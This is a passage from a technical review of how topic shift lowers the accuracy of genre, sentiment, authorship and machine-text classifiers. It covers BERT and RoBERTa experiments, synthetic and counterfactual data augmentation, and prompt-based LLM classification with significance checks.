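where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a word is likely in a topic if its vector points in a similar direction. The trained model gives any document a score for each topic. An Amazon review of a Brazilian jazz album, for example, is a review by origin and scores highest on "Entertainment".

Roussinov and Sharoff chose 25 topics because that number gave the best combination of coherence (the top words of a topic occur together) and diversity (different topics have different top words). They read the keywords and some of the documents to name the topics. One of the 25 consists of dates left over from badly cleaned web pages, so it is not really a subject.

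For each topic, the on-topic training set contained the texts of each genre that scored highest on that topic, and the off-topic set contained those that scored lowest. Both sets were built with 30, 100 and 1,000 texts per genre. The test set contained 300 other on-topic texts per genre. At each size, the two training sets had the same number of texts in each genre, so neither the amount of data nor the class proportions can explain a difference in the classifiers' scores.

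Roussinov and Sharoff also tried to make the six sources harder to recognise. They gave the classifiers only 1,000 consecutive characters from a random position in each document, because the opening question of a StackExchange page, for instance, could have revealed the source. They removed all numbers and punctuation as well.

### How much accuracy the classifiers lost

The table shows F1 scores averaged over the 25 topics.

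| Model | Training texts per genre | On-topic training | Off-topic training | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 24.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 29.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 16.1 |
| BERT-large | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 29.6 |
| BERT-large | 100 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT-large | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 16.3 |

More training data helped, but off-topic texts helped much less than on-topic ones. RoBERTa scored 78.8 with 1,000 off-topic texts per genre, barely more than the 77.0 it reached with 30 on-topic texts. BERT did considerably worse with 1,000 off-topic texts than with 30 on-topic ones. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa scored about 10 points higher than BERT whether the training texts were on-topic or off-topic, so the change of topic lowered both models' scores by about the same amount.

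Human raters reached 93% on a sample of 100 texts per genre, so the short windows usually contained enough information to identify the genre. RoBERTa matched them after training on 1,000 on-topic texts per genre, but scored about 14 points lower after training on off-topic texts.

For RoBERTa, on-topic training gave a higher score than off-topic training for every topic at all three training sizes, but the drop varied widely between topics. With 1,000 texts per genre, the score fell from 97.3 to 95.3 for geography and from 96.0 to 62.3 for software. The figures for single topics are not very stable, since the drop for geography was 30 points with 100 texts per genre. Roussinov and Sharoff could not find a clear pattern in which topics had the largest drops.

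### What remains confounded

On-topic training helps in two ways that this experiment cannot separate. It teaches the classifier the vocabulary of the test topic, and it makes topic much less useful as a shortcut for identifying genre, because all six genres in the training set are about roughly the same subject. In an off-topic set, the usual subjects differ by genre. Amazon reviews, for example, are often about books and music, so a classifier can learn to treat words about music as signs of a review. A third classifier, trained on all six genres about a single topic other than the test topic, would show how much of the drop comes from such shortcuts.

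The experiment also compares two extremes. The off-topic texts are those least related to the test topic, whereas a developer's training data will often include at least a few related texts. With this much data, the typical loss from a change of topic is therefore probably smaller than 16 points.

A more serious problem is that each genre comes from only one source. A classifier may have learned how Amazon customers write rather than what makes a text a review, and removing punctuation does not remove their habits of phrasing. These habits help both classifiers because the test reviews also come from Amazon. The off-topic score could therefore be lower than 78.8 for reviews from another website, where both the topic and the source would be new.

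Some topics are also rare in some genres. If the 16,389 news texts were spread evenly over 25 topics, there would be about 656 per topic, but the largest experiment uses 1,300 per topic (1,000 for training and 300 for testing). Many of the "on-topic" news texts must therefore be only loosely related to their topic. The same experiment uses only one review in a thousand, so the selection of reviews can be much stricter. As a result, how strongly a text relates to its topic can be a clue to its genre, even in the on-topic sets.

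### An earlier test on newspaper articles

Long before BERT, Petrenz and Webber (2011) avoided the problem of separate sources in *Stable Classification of Text Genres* by taking all genres from one newspaper, the *New York Times*. They trained classifiers on 12,927 texts in which each genre covered only one topic: news reports were about education, editorials about defence and letters to the editor about medicine. One test set had the same three pairings, and the other had the six remaining ones, such as letters about defence and news reports about medicine.

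Of the two methods that did best on the familiar pairings, one used word counts and the other, following Sharoff and colleagues, used strings of four characters. Both did significantly worse on the new pairings, and the accuracy of the word-count method fell below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall below chance because a classifier that has learned to associate military vocabulary with editorials will label a letter about defence as an editorial.

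Features that seem less tied to topic can also mislead a classifier. A classifier using 13 simple features, such as average sentence length and the frequency of "I" and "which", was 72.9% accurate on the familiar pairings and 70.8% accurate on the new ones. When Petrenz and Webber added the frequencies of 36 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 87.1% on the familiar pairings but only to 72.5% on the new ones, so most of the apparent improvement depended on topic.

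Nouns caused much of the loss of accuracy. Plural nouns made up 8.0% of the words in texts about education and 6.3% in texts about defence, but their share hardly differed between genres. Past-tense verbs were a much better sign of genre, because they made up 4.8% of the words in news reports and only 1.8% in letters, and their share varied little between topics. When only the frequency of past-tense verbs was added to the 13 simple features, accuracy no longer differed significantly between the two test sets.

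This experiment is harsher than Roussinov and Sharoff's because genre and topic coincide perfectly in its training data, so the classifier has no evidence about which one to learn. It also measures a source drop rather than a target drop. Rezapour Asheghi (2015), in *Human Annotation and Automatic Detection of Web Genres*, argues that Petrenz and Webber did not use the correct set-up for testing transfer between topics. She describes a stricter design in which all genres in the training data share one topic and one author, while the test texts have a different topic and author. This would largely prevent the classifier from using topic as a shortcut during training.

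Register, the variety of language used in a given situation, is closely related to genre. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) extracted the words that mattered most to register classifiers and found both topical and functional ones, though it did not control for topic. The top words for interactive discussion included "question", "forum" and "answer", which would probably be useful on any subject.

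### Sentiment, emotion and authorship

In sentiment analysis, the Amazon experiments come close to changing only the topic, because the product category changes but the website and the star ratings stay the same. Classifiers of an older type than BERT were about 13 points less accurate on book reviews when trained on reviews of kitchen appliances instead of books.

The loss can be much smaller if the training data still cover many topics. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, used a topic model to divide each of several corpora into 8 to 13 topics. They left each topic out of the training data in turn and tested RoBERTa-based classifiers on both the missing topic and the remaining ones. Averaging the results over all the topics should largely cancel out differences in difficulty between them.

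For emotion labels, the average F1 score was 66 on topics in the training data and 62 on topics left out of it. The gap was 1 point for tweets and fairy tales but 9 points for ISEAR, a collection of people's descriptions of emotional events. A classifier trained without texts about death labelled "When one of my closest friends died unexpectantly" as joy. Wegge and Klinger suspect that it had learned to associate friends with love and therefore with joy. But leaving out the texts about death also made the classifier much worse on other topics, so it must have learned something more general from them.

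Authorship research offers more direct evidence that training on varied topics helps. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026) describes experiments by Sapkota and colleagues on texts that 21 students wrote about six assigned topics. For online chats, training on one topic and testing on another lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 13.1%. Training on several other topics gave significantly better results than training on one in all 24 comparisons, with four documents per author in both cases. A developer who cannot get texts on the target topic may therefore still gain by collecting texts on a wider range of other topics.

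A lower score does not show whether a classifier confused the topic with the author or failed to recognise the author's style. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, separated these two kinds of error using articles by 12 *Guardian* columnists. They divided the columnists into two groups of six and trained a classifier on one topic for the first group and another for the second. In the test articles, the groups swapped topics. A classifier that relies on topic will tend to pick a columnist from the wrong group. Random errors would fall in the wrong group about 55% of the time, because it contains 6 of the 11 wrong answers.

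With traditional style features, such as word length and punctuation, the classifier chose someone from the wrong group in 57% of its errors, close to the random rate. The figure was 79% for word sequences and 83% for a method that built a separate RoBERTa-based language model for each author. This RoBERTa method identified the author correctly 57.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for a simple classifier that combined style features with part-of-speech sequences. Pretraining did not protect against topic confusion here. However, Altakrori and colleagues had only about ten training articles per author, and they trained only the final layer when they used BERT and RoBERTa as ordinary classifiers. Full fine-tuning on more data might have worked better.

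One way to stop a classifier from using topic is to remove the features related to it. Wang describes an older study of two Greek journalists in which Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 features that seemed unrelated to topic. Accuracy in classifying topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, about the level of chance, while accuracy in classifying author fell only from 96% to 93%.

Wegge and Klinger tried something similar with gradient reversal, which trains a network to predict the emotion while making the topic harder to predict from its internal representation. On ISEAR, this raised the F1 score on topics missing from the training data from 59 to 65. On a collection of tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, it cut the score from 46 to 23. They conclude that the classifier had relied so heavily on topic in those tweets that it could not find enough other evidence of emotion.

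## Synthetic training texts as a remedy

A developer can have a language model write the labelled texts that the training set lacks, instead of removing topical features. This is called synthetic augmentation. Some methods need unlabelled texts from the target topic or source to guide the model. Others need only the original training texts or a description of the classes, so a developer can use them before seeing any texts from the target.

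### Writing texts on the missing topic

Roussinov and Sharoff tried to close the gap in their genre experiment with a method that uses unlabelled on-topic texts. It begins by reducing each text to a few keywords that represent its topic. Besides the score L(D,t) of each document D for each topic t, their topic model gives every word w a score L(w,t) between 0 and 1. The score of a word within a document is

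score(w, D) = Σ_i Σ_t L(D,t) · L(w,t)

where i runs over the occurrences of w in D and t over the 25 topics. Suppose a review scores 0.8 for entertainment and 0.2 for finance. If "album" scores 0.6 for entertainment and 0 for finance and occurs three times, its total is 3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.44. A single "price", with 0.1 for entertainment and 0.7 for finance, gets 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22. The program keeps the ten highest-scoring words in their original order, repetitions included, and discards the rest. A review of a reggae album becomes a string that starts "form music set fire album".

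Roussinov and Sharoff next trained a text generator for each of the six genres, using the small version of T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. Each generator learned to write a text from its keywords, using only the off-topic training texts of its own genre. One shared generator with a marker for the genre gave weaker results.

Finally, the program extracts keywords from unlabelled on-topic texts and gives them to the generators, which can turn the same keywords into an encyclopedia article, a product review and an opinion piece, each with a known genre label. Roussinov and Sharoff added one synthetic text for each original. Words such as "album" then appear under every genre label, so the classifier should rely on them less to predict genre.

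The generated texts are poor. For example, the encyclopedia article generated from the reggae keywords describes a performer called Eve who "mixed wits and wits". Even so, the average F1 score over the 25 topics rose for both classifiers.

| Model | Training texts per genre | Off-topic texts only | With synthetic texts, no topic control | With topic-controlled texts | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
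| RoBERTa-large | 30 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 58.1 | 24% |
| RoBERTa-large | 100 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 65.1 | 13% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 18% |
| BERT-large | 30 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 55.2 | 18% |
| BERT-large | 100 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 11% |
| BERT-large | 1,000 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 71.9 | 19% |

The last column shows the gain as a fraction of the gap between on-topic and off-topic training. RoBERTa recovered about a quarter of this gap with 30 texts per genre and a little under a fifth with 1,000. Synthetic texts written without topic control produced no detectable gain.

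Roussinov and Sharoff report that all the gains from topic control are significant at the 0.01 level in a paired t-test. For RoBERTa with 1,000 texts per genre, the p-value calculated from their published topic scores is about 0.007 in a one-sided test and 0.015 in a two-sided one. The average gain is probably real, but the gains vary widely by topic. Five topics (software, sports, travel, nature and "Life") gained between 10 and 17 points, while the other 20 gained only 0.7 points on average, and eight of those lost accuracy. The four topics with the highest scores before augmentation all declined. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, but a developer whose classifier already transfers well has little reason to add synthetic texts.

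Roussinov and Sharoff also ran ablations, changing or removing one part of the method at a time, which helps to show where the gain comes from. When they shuffled the genre labels of the synthetic texts, the scores fell back to the level without augmentation, so the extra text alone does not help. Taking the keywords from random off-topic documents also removed the gain (78.6 for RoBERTa with 1,000 texts per genre). Training on synthetic texts alone gave 78.6 as well, about the same as training on the real off-topic texts. Only the combination reached 81.7, so the two kinds of text seem to complement each other. Adding 3,000 or 5,000 synthetic texts per genre instead of 1,000 made no significant difference.

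The number of keywords also affects the results, which were best with 10 to 20. With very few, the generator has no control over the topic. With more than 100, practically every word except small ones such as "the" and "of" becomes a keyword, so the generator learns to put the missing small words back rather than to write about a given subject.

Roussinov and Sharoff found that synthetic texts can recover little of the lost accuracy where topic and genre nearly coincide. Most legal texts in their corpus are news reports, so the review generator had almost no examples to learn from when it had to write a review from keywords such as "court" and "rights". Their scores support this explanation only in part. With 30 texts per genre, augmentation lowered RoBERTa's F1 score on law from 51.3 to 47.0, but with 1,000 it raised the score from 75.2 to 83.2, closing nearly half of the gap for that topic.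 A larger training set may give the generators enough examples of unusual combinations of topic and genre.

The keywords came from the test texts, with the genre labels hidden. A developer can draw keywords from any batch of unlabelled texts in the same way, but the experiment does not show how well the classifier would do on later texts on the same topic that were not used to find keywords.

### LLM-written texts modelled on the target source

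T5-small is tiny by current standards, and a stronger generator should write more convincing texts. That alone may not be enough, as Yung, Suresh and colleagues found in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Cross-domain Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025), using three open LLMs from 2023 and 2024. Their classifier had to decide how two passages are related, for example as cause or contrast, when no word such as "because" marks the relation. They trained it on the Penn Discourse Treebank, a labelled corpus of newspaper text, and tested it on European Parliament debates, Wikipedia and novels.

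For each target domain, Yung and colleagues took 4,000 unlabelled sentences and asked an LLM to continue each one in 14 ways, one per relation, which gave 56,000 synthetic pairs per LLM. They then filtered the pairs using the classifier trained on the treebank. The strictest filter kept only pairs whose intended relation matched the classifier's prediction, which left about 10,500 of the pairs written by Mistral 7B. Further training on these changed accuracy from 42.0% to 40.5% on the debates, from 45.6% to 47.1% on Wikipedia and from 44.0% to 44.9% on novels. None of these changes was significant, although with three training runs per model the test could have missed a small gain. Training on the roughly 43,000 pairs that passed a looser filter cut accuracy on the debates to 21.7%.

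A strict check on the synthetic examples keeps those that the old classifier already classifies correctly, while a loose one admits many that do not express the intended relation. Yung and colleagues also found that valid synthetic pairs were often highly prototypical, whereas relations in real texts tend to be ambiguous. Pseudo-labelling, in which the old classifier labels real passages from the target domain and is then retrained on those labels, did about as well without any generated text. Their task is unusually hard, so synthetic texts may help more with classifying sentiment or genre.

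Target texts can also guide the style of synthetic texts. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that recognise a user's intent in customer chats, such as changing a booking. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the training dialogues from definitions of the intents. To make the dialogues sound more human, the researchers had an LLM rephrase real user messages in its own style, then trained a smaller model to turn the rephrased messages back into the originals. They applied this model to the synthetic messages. The method requires real messages from the target application, but they don't need intent labels.

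They compared this rewriting with describing a style in the original prompt, such as formal questions, short keyword queries or slang. Describing a style requires no target texts. On real trip-planning chats, a classifier based on Llama-3.2-1B was 66.0% accurate after training on plain synthetic dialogues. The general T5-based rewriting model raised this to 70.7%, and style descriptions in the prompt raised it to 75.1%. Prompting for style also gave higher accuracy in two of the other three combinations of classifier and dataset. With a DistilRoBERTa classifier on the trip-planning chats, the same rewriting lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 60.4%. One reason may be that rewritten dialogues can stop matching their labels. According to an LLM check of the dialogues, this model changed the user's intent in 7.4% of cases.

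### Generating texts without any from the target

The style of synthetic texts can affect a classifier even when the classes differ in meaning. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested this by training on synthetic texts for two intents and on human texts for all the others. The average F1 score for the two synthetic intents was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when every class was synthetic. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize those two intents by the LLM's style, so it missed them in texts from real users. Developers run the same risk whenever they generate texts only for rare classes. Roussinov and Sharoff avoided it by adding equal numbers of synthetic texts for all six genres.

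Varying the topic helped less in these dialogues. Adding details such as the destination or the number of travellers improved the Llama classifier but lowered DistilRoBERTa's accuracy on both datasets, including a drop from 63.4% to 59.5% on the trip-planning chats. This is compatible with the genre experiments, because such details vary the content within one application rather than adding a target topic missing from the training texts. The synthetic dialogues were also less effective as training data than human ones. With the largest synthetic sets, the Llama classifier reached 76.5% on the trip-planning chats, compared with 84.3% after training on real chats.

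The loss can be much larger. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had open LLMs write substitutes for SST-5, a version of the film-review collection SST with five classes from very negative to very positive. They trained RoBERTa-large on each substitute and on the same number of human-written reviews, then tested each trained model on SST-5 and on Yelp reviews of businesses. These are the accuracies in percent.

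| Training texts | Tested on SST-5 | Tested on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 43.0 | 37.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 40.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 38.3 | 44.1 |

Although the human reviews were about films rather than businesses, they gave an advantage of 13 to 19.5 points on Yelp. The LLMs produced many near-duplicates of their own texts and of the human examples. Lago and colleagues filtered out these near-duplicates, so they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many texts to match the size of the human datasets across their tasks. Most synthetic reviews were easier to learn than real ones. Elaborate prompts, including some that asked for ambiguous examples, had no consistent effect on this. The generators were small open models, and stronger ones might do better.

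One way to make synthetic texts more varied is to give the generator a different persona each time. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for hate speech. GPT-4o inferred descriptions of likely authors from hateful posts on the 4chan forum, and the researchers added general-purpose personas from an existing collection. They selected 2,285 dissimilar personas and asked eight LLMs to write what each persona might think, positively or negatively, about 34 identity groups. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automatic judges labelled it hateful. The resulting balanced training set has 67,452 texts.

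Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier did clearly better when its training texts were more varied, even if their number stayed the same. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a relative of BERT, on 2,000 texts and tested it on four outside benchmarks. Its average F1 score was 64.5 when the texts came from one LLM and covered one identity group, and 72.6 when they came from eight LLMs and covered all 34 groups. Training on 10,000 texts from one LLM about five groups did no better, at 72.4, while training on the full set gave 77.6.

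The average over the four benchmarks hides a difference between HateBenchSet, which LLMs wrote, and the three human-written benchmarks. The next table therefore lists them separately, with F1 scores before and after fine-tuning on *PersonaHate*. The first four classifiers had already been trained on hate speech or toxicity data, and Llama-3.1-8B started as a zero-shot classifier.

| Classifier | Machine-written benchmark | Average of three human-written benchmarks |
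|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

For the four existing detectors, most of the improvement is on machine-written text. Cardiff-RoBERTa, already trained on 13 hate speech datasets, fell from 90.8 to 84.6 on the Davidson collection of human-written tweets. Llama gained much more on human-written posts, but part of that gain may come from learning how to apply the label at all. Zhang and colleagues also chose the four-vote threshold using HateXplain, one of the human-written benchmarks, so the test data had a small influence on the method.

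The pipeline can also generate texts on a specified topic. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts on six subjects, including vaccines, face masks and the Capitol riot, and fine-tuned models on them. On a benchmark of real posts about these subjects, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.0 to 76.7 and Cardiff-RoBERTa from 61.1 to 72.7. The best commercial model they tested, GPT-4o-mini, scored 69.8 without examples. The fine-tuned models' gains are large for so few texts, but Zhang and colleagues did not test 540 synthetic texts on other subjects, a control that would match Roussinov and Sharoff's random-keyword test. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement depended on the topic.

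### Counterfactual rewriting

LLMs can also remove shortcuts from a developer's existing training texts. In counterfactual rewriting, the LLM changes a labelled text just enough to reverse its label. If the training set contains both a favourable and an unfavourable version of a review that mentions Spielberg, the name no longer predicts the label. The method needs nothing from the target source, but it only removes shortcuts, so the classifier does not learn the vocabulary of a new topic.

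In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the kinds of words that decide the label by deleting one part of speech at a time, such as all verbs, and checking how far a trained classifier's accuracy fell. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to reverse each text's label by changing mainly words of those kinds. One film review that began "Long, boring, blasphemous" became "Short, exciting, delightful". The example also shows the limits of the method, since a film's length need not decide whether a review is favourable.

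*SALAD* adds a second kind of altered text, in which a placeholder replaces some unimportant words and the label stays the same. Training moves each original closer to this version in the classifier's internal representation and further from the counterfactual. With 1,707 film reviews as the original training set, RoBERTa-large had these accuracies on other sources.

| Test source | Ordinary fine-tuning | *SALAD* |
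|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| SST-2 | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Food reviews | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Tweets | 73.0 | 85.4 |

The average rose from 85.6% to 92.2%, entirely because of improvements on the two sources where ordinary fine-tuning had done badly. Randomly replacing and deleting words, which needs no LLM, reached 90.4%. In a separate test that used the official training sets where these existed, the average gain was 2 points when a classifier was trained on one of SST-2, IMDb and food reviews and tested on another.

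The counterfactuals also do not account for all of the improvement. When Bae and colleagues added them without the second kind of text and the special training objective, average accuracy was 89.6% on the new sentiment sources and 68.8% in natural language inference. For natural language inference, ordinary fine-tuning reached 73.6% and the full method 74.5%. Counterfactuals written by people also lowered accuracy on that task, to 71.6%, so poor LLM writing cannot be the only cause of the drop. Minimal edits may teach the classifier to attend to the few words that the writer tends to change.

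Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used rewriting to target known shortcuts in the same task. In the SNLI dataset, a classifier that sees only the second sentence of each pair is 61.6% accurate, even though the label depends on whether that sentence follows from or contradicts the first. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the second sentences, always with the label "contradiction". GPT-5-mini rewrote the first sentence to change the label while leaving the suspicious phrase in place. A panel of LLMs had to approve each pair unanimously.

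Román Jaimes then trained a small classifier, ELECTRA-Small, on these pairs and a fresh random sample of the original data in each pass, to keep it accurate on the original task. The share of test pairs in which it labelled both versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell by one point to 88.4%. The experiment shows that the classifier relied less on those phrases. Because the 468 test pairs came from the same dataset and rewriting pipeline as the training pairs, it does not show that the classifier would do better on a new source.

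An LLM can also write a whole collection without the unwanted correlations. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes about 364,000 synthetic posts in which neither the target group nor particular expressions predict the class. Adding them to the training data improved generalisation to unfamiliar expressions without lowering performance on the original data. Poor synthetic texts can lower accuracy, however. In multilingual topic classification, *Macro* (2026) compared several ways of producing counterfactuals. Those from its own method improved accuracy on both original test sets, but those from a weaker method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

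Because such results vary, some researchers avoid altered texts altogether. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Beyond Domains* (2026), cite evidence that augmentation can distort a text's meaning and sometimes lowers accuracy. They instead train a classifier with deliberately wrong domain labels, so that it learns to ignore where a text came from. With one Amazon product category left out of training at a time, they report an average of 92.0%, compared with 91.9% for the next-best method. The lead was larger, 78.2% to 75.5%, in detecting rumours in tweets about five news events, where the event being tested was left out of training. However, the evidence they cite against augmentation dates from 2017 to 2019 and concerns changes to individual words, so it is weak evidence about texts written by current LLMs.

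## Experiments on language models given examples from another topic

An LLM classifier needs no training set, so a developer can do without synthetic texts. But any labelled examples in the prompt can come from another topic, and several experiments have measured how much this reduces accuracy.

### A trial with ChatGPT in 2023

Roussinov and Sharoff ran a first test in March and April 2023 on the online version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They drew 72 random combinations of one topic and two genres from their genre corpus and topic model. Each prompt gave five examples of each genre, labelled only "Class 1" and "Class 2", and asked for at least three criteria that separate the classes. ChatGPT then applied each criterion to a test text on the chosen topic and combined the results into a decision. In one prompt, the first Class 1 example was an encyclopedia article about a darts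 player, the first Class 2 example was a report of a football match, and the test text was an encyclopedia article about a Broadway actress.

ChatGPT was right 83% of the time with on-topic examples and 42% of the time with off-topic ones. People were right 88% of the time on the same task. Roussinov and Sharoff call the trial exploratory and report no significance test, but the percentages match 60 and 30 correct answers out of 72. If both conditions used the same 72 test texts, McNemar's statistic is at least 16.7 however the errors overlap, far above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

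The 42% is odd, because guessing between two classes would give 50% on average. It may be bad luck, since guessing would give a score at least that far from 50% about one time in five. But ChatGPT also made mistakes that could push a score below chance. Roussinov and Sharoff noticed that with off-topic examples it more often misapplied a criterion, used a different criterion from the one it had stated, or swapped the two classes at the last step, which turns a correct analysis into a wrong answer. Some criteria were also about topic, such as "Class 1 texts provided are about musicians and their careers", and these were more prominent with off-topic examples. Such a criterion gives the wrong answer whenever the subject of the test text is closer to the examples of the other genre. Roussinov and Sharoff read the answers informally, so their observations don't show how much each kind of mistake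 contributed.

### Six language models and 25 topics

Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2025) later ran a larger and better controlled experiment, reported in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' programming interfaces, which are easier to control than a chat window. They kept the corpus, the topic model and the 1,000-character windows from the BERT experiments. For each of the 25 topics, they randomly picked two genres and ten test texts on that topic, five of each genre, for a total of 250 test texts per model. Each prompt contained five examples, which probably means five of each genre, as in the ChatGPT trial.

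The second task was to tell human-written texts from machine-written ones. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the machine texts, imitating the topic and style of documents in the corpus. The task covered only opinion articles, news and reviews. Roussinov and colleagues left out encyclopedia articles and instructions because the imitations had a visibly different structure. They left out personal blogs because some contained adult content, which led the model to refuse.

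The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns of figures show results from the same basic prompt, and the third gives the target drop, which is the difference between them in points. The last two columns show results from prompts that tell the model to ignore the topic. Within each task, the models with the largest drops come first.

| Task and model | On-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic examples, basic prompt | Target drop | Off-topic, simple control | Off-topic, detailed control |
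|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genre** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 13.6 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 11.2 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 10.4 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 8.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 8.8 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| **Machine-written text** | | | | | |
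| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 17.6 | 68.4 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 14.4 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 8.8 | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 |

Every model did worse at classifying genre when given off-topic examples. GPT-4o had the highest score with on-topic examples but also the largest drop, 21.6 points, so a more accurate model was not necessarily more robust. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 8.8 points and had the best off-topic score. GPT-3.5 lost 10.4 points, a quarter of the 41 points lost in the ChatGPT trial, although ChatGPT ran on a version of the same model. The prompts and exact model versions differed, and the earlier trial was small, so its 41-point drop is a poor estimate of the usual loss.

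One of the published prompts shows how off-topic examples can mislead. The topic is entertainment, Class 1 is reviews and Class 2 is personal blogs. The first review is about a hiking book, and the first blog post is about a small child who has hurt his arm. A model might reasonably infer that Class 1 is about the outdoors and Class 2 is about family life, but neither rule helps classify the test text, a review of a reggae album. If all the examples were about music, the obvious remaining difference between the classes would be how the texts are written.

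The drop in detecting machine-written text is harder to explain. Claude 3 Sonnet imitated the topics of the human texts, so topic should hardly separate the two classes even in the off-topic examples. With only a few examples per class, the classes could still differ in subject by chance. The signs of machine writing may also vary with the topic, for instance by appearing in different phrases in a film review and a political article. On-topic examples would then be more informative, and the drop would not come from the model using topic as a shortcut.

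### Checking the significance

Roussinov and colleagues report that all of these drops are significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, except for GPT-3.5 on machine-written text, where there is no drop. They don't report how the errors overlap, but the totals are enough to calculate the smallest possible test statistic. On genre, GPT-4o classified 226 of the 250 texts correctly with on-topic examples and 172 with off-topic ones. The statistic is smallest if the two conditions disagree as often as possible, which would mean that all 24 texts missed with on-topic examples were classified correctly with off-topic ones. There would then be 78 disagreements in one direction and 24 in the other, giving a statistic of 54² / 102 = 28.6.

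For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the totals are 211 and 189, and the minimum possible value is 22² / 100 = 4.84. The minimum on genre is also above 3.84 for the other four models, though only just for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 3.90. On machine-written text the minimum is 14.9 for GPT-4o and 13.2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but 3.56 for Claude 3 Sonnet, so whether Claude 3 Sonnet's value exceeds 3.84 depends on the overlap.

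These values assume 250 independent texts, which is too generous because the ten texts on a topic share the same examples and pair of genres. In the genre task, the model also writes one list of criteria and applies it to the whole series of test texts, so a bad list can spoil several answers. If the differences between the two conditions have a correlation of r within a topic, the statistic must be divided by about 1 + 9r. Even if the two conditions disagreed on as many texts as possible, GPT-4o's drop on genre would stay significant up to a correlation of about 0.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would cease to be significant at about 0.03. That assumption is very pessimistic, because two runs of one model on the same texts would rarely disagree so often. With 50 disagreements instead of 100, the limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about 0.17.

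A paired test over the 25 topic averages would avoid the problem, but Roussinov and colleagues publish only the overall averages. All six models did worse on genre, which is some evidence of a real drop. However, the models were given much the same material, so an unlucky choice of examples could have hurt them all. The drop for GPT-4o seems reliable, but the smaller drops are less certain.

### Telling the model to ignore the topic

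The basic genre prompt tells the model to list at least three criteria that separate the two classes and then apply them. The version with simple control adds that the classes should differ "in terms of genre (writing style), but not in topics or length". Detailed control keeps this wording and adds a long list of features to consider, including formality, sentence structure, the purpose of the text, the use of the first or second person, and references to studies. It also tells the model not to use the topic and lists 19 subjects to avoid mentioning, such as business, travel and religion.

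For machine-written text the prompts are simpler. With the basic version, the model must list its answers without explanations. Simple control adds a one-sentence instruction not to use topic as a criterion. Detailed control expands this instruction, lists the same kind of subjects and adds an instruction to focus on how the texts are written, without naming particular features of style.

With off-topic examples, detailed control raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.8% to 76.0% on genre and from 65.2% to 85.2% on machine-written text. The gain on machine-written text is 50 texts out of 250, and McNemar's statistic is at least 20 however the errors overlap. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 6.4 points on genre, and the single phrase in simple control produced nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain. The other three models gained only 1.2 to 2.4 points on genre, or three to six texts,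 which is little evidence that the prompt helped them.

The effect does not seem to depend on the exact wording. When Roussinov and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the detailed genre prompt three times, accuracy stayed between 75.6% and 76.4%. Three versions of the basic prompt gave 67.6% to 68.4%.

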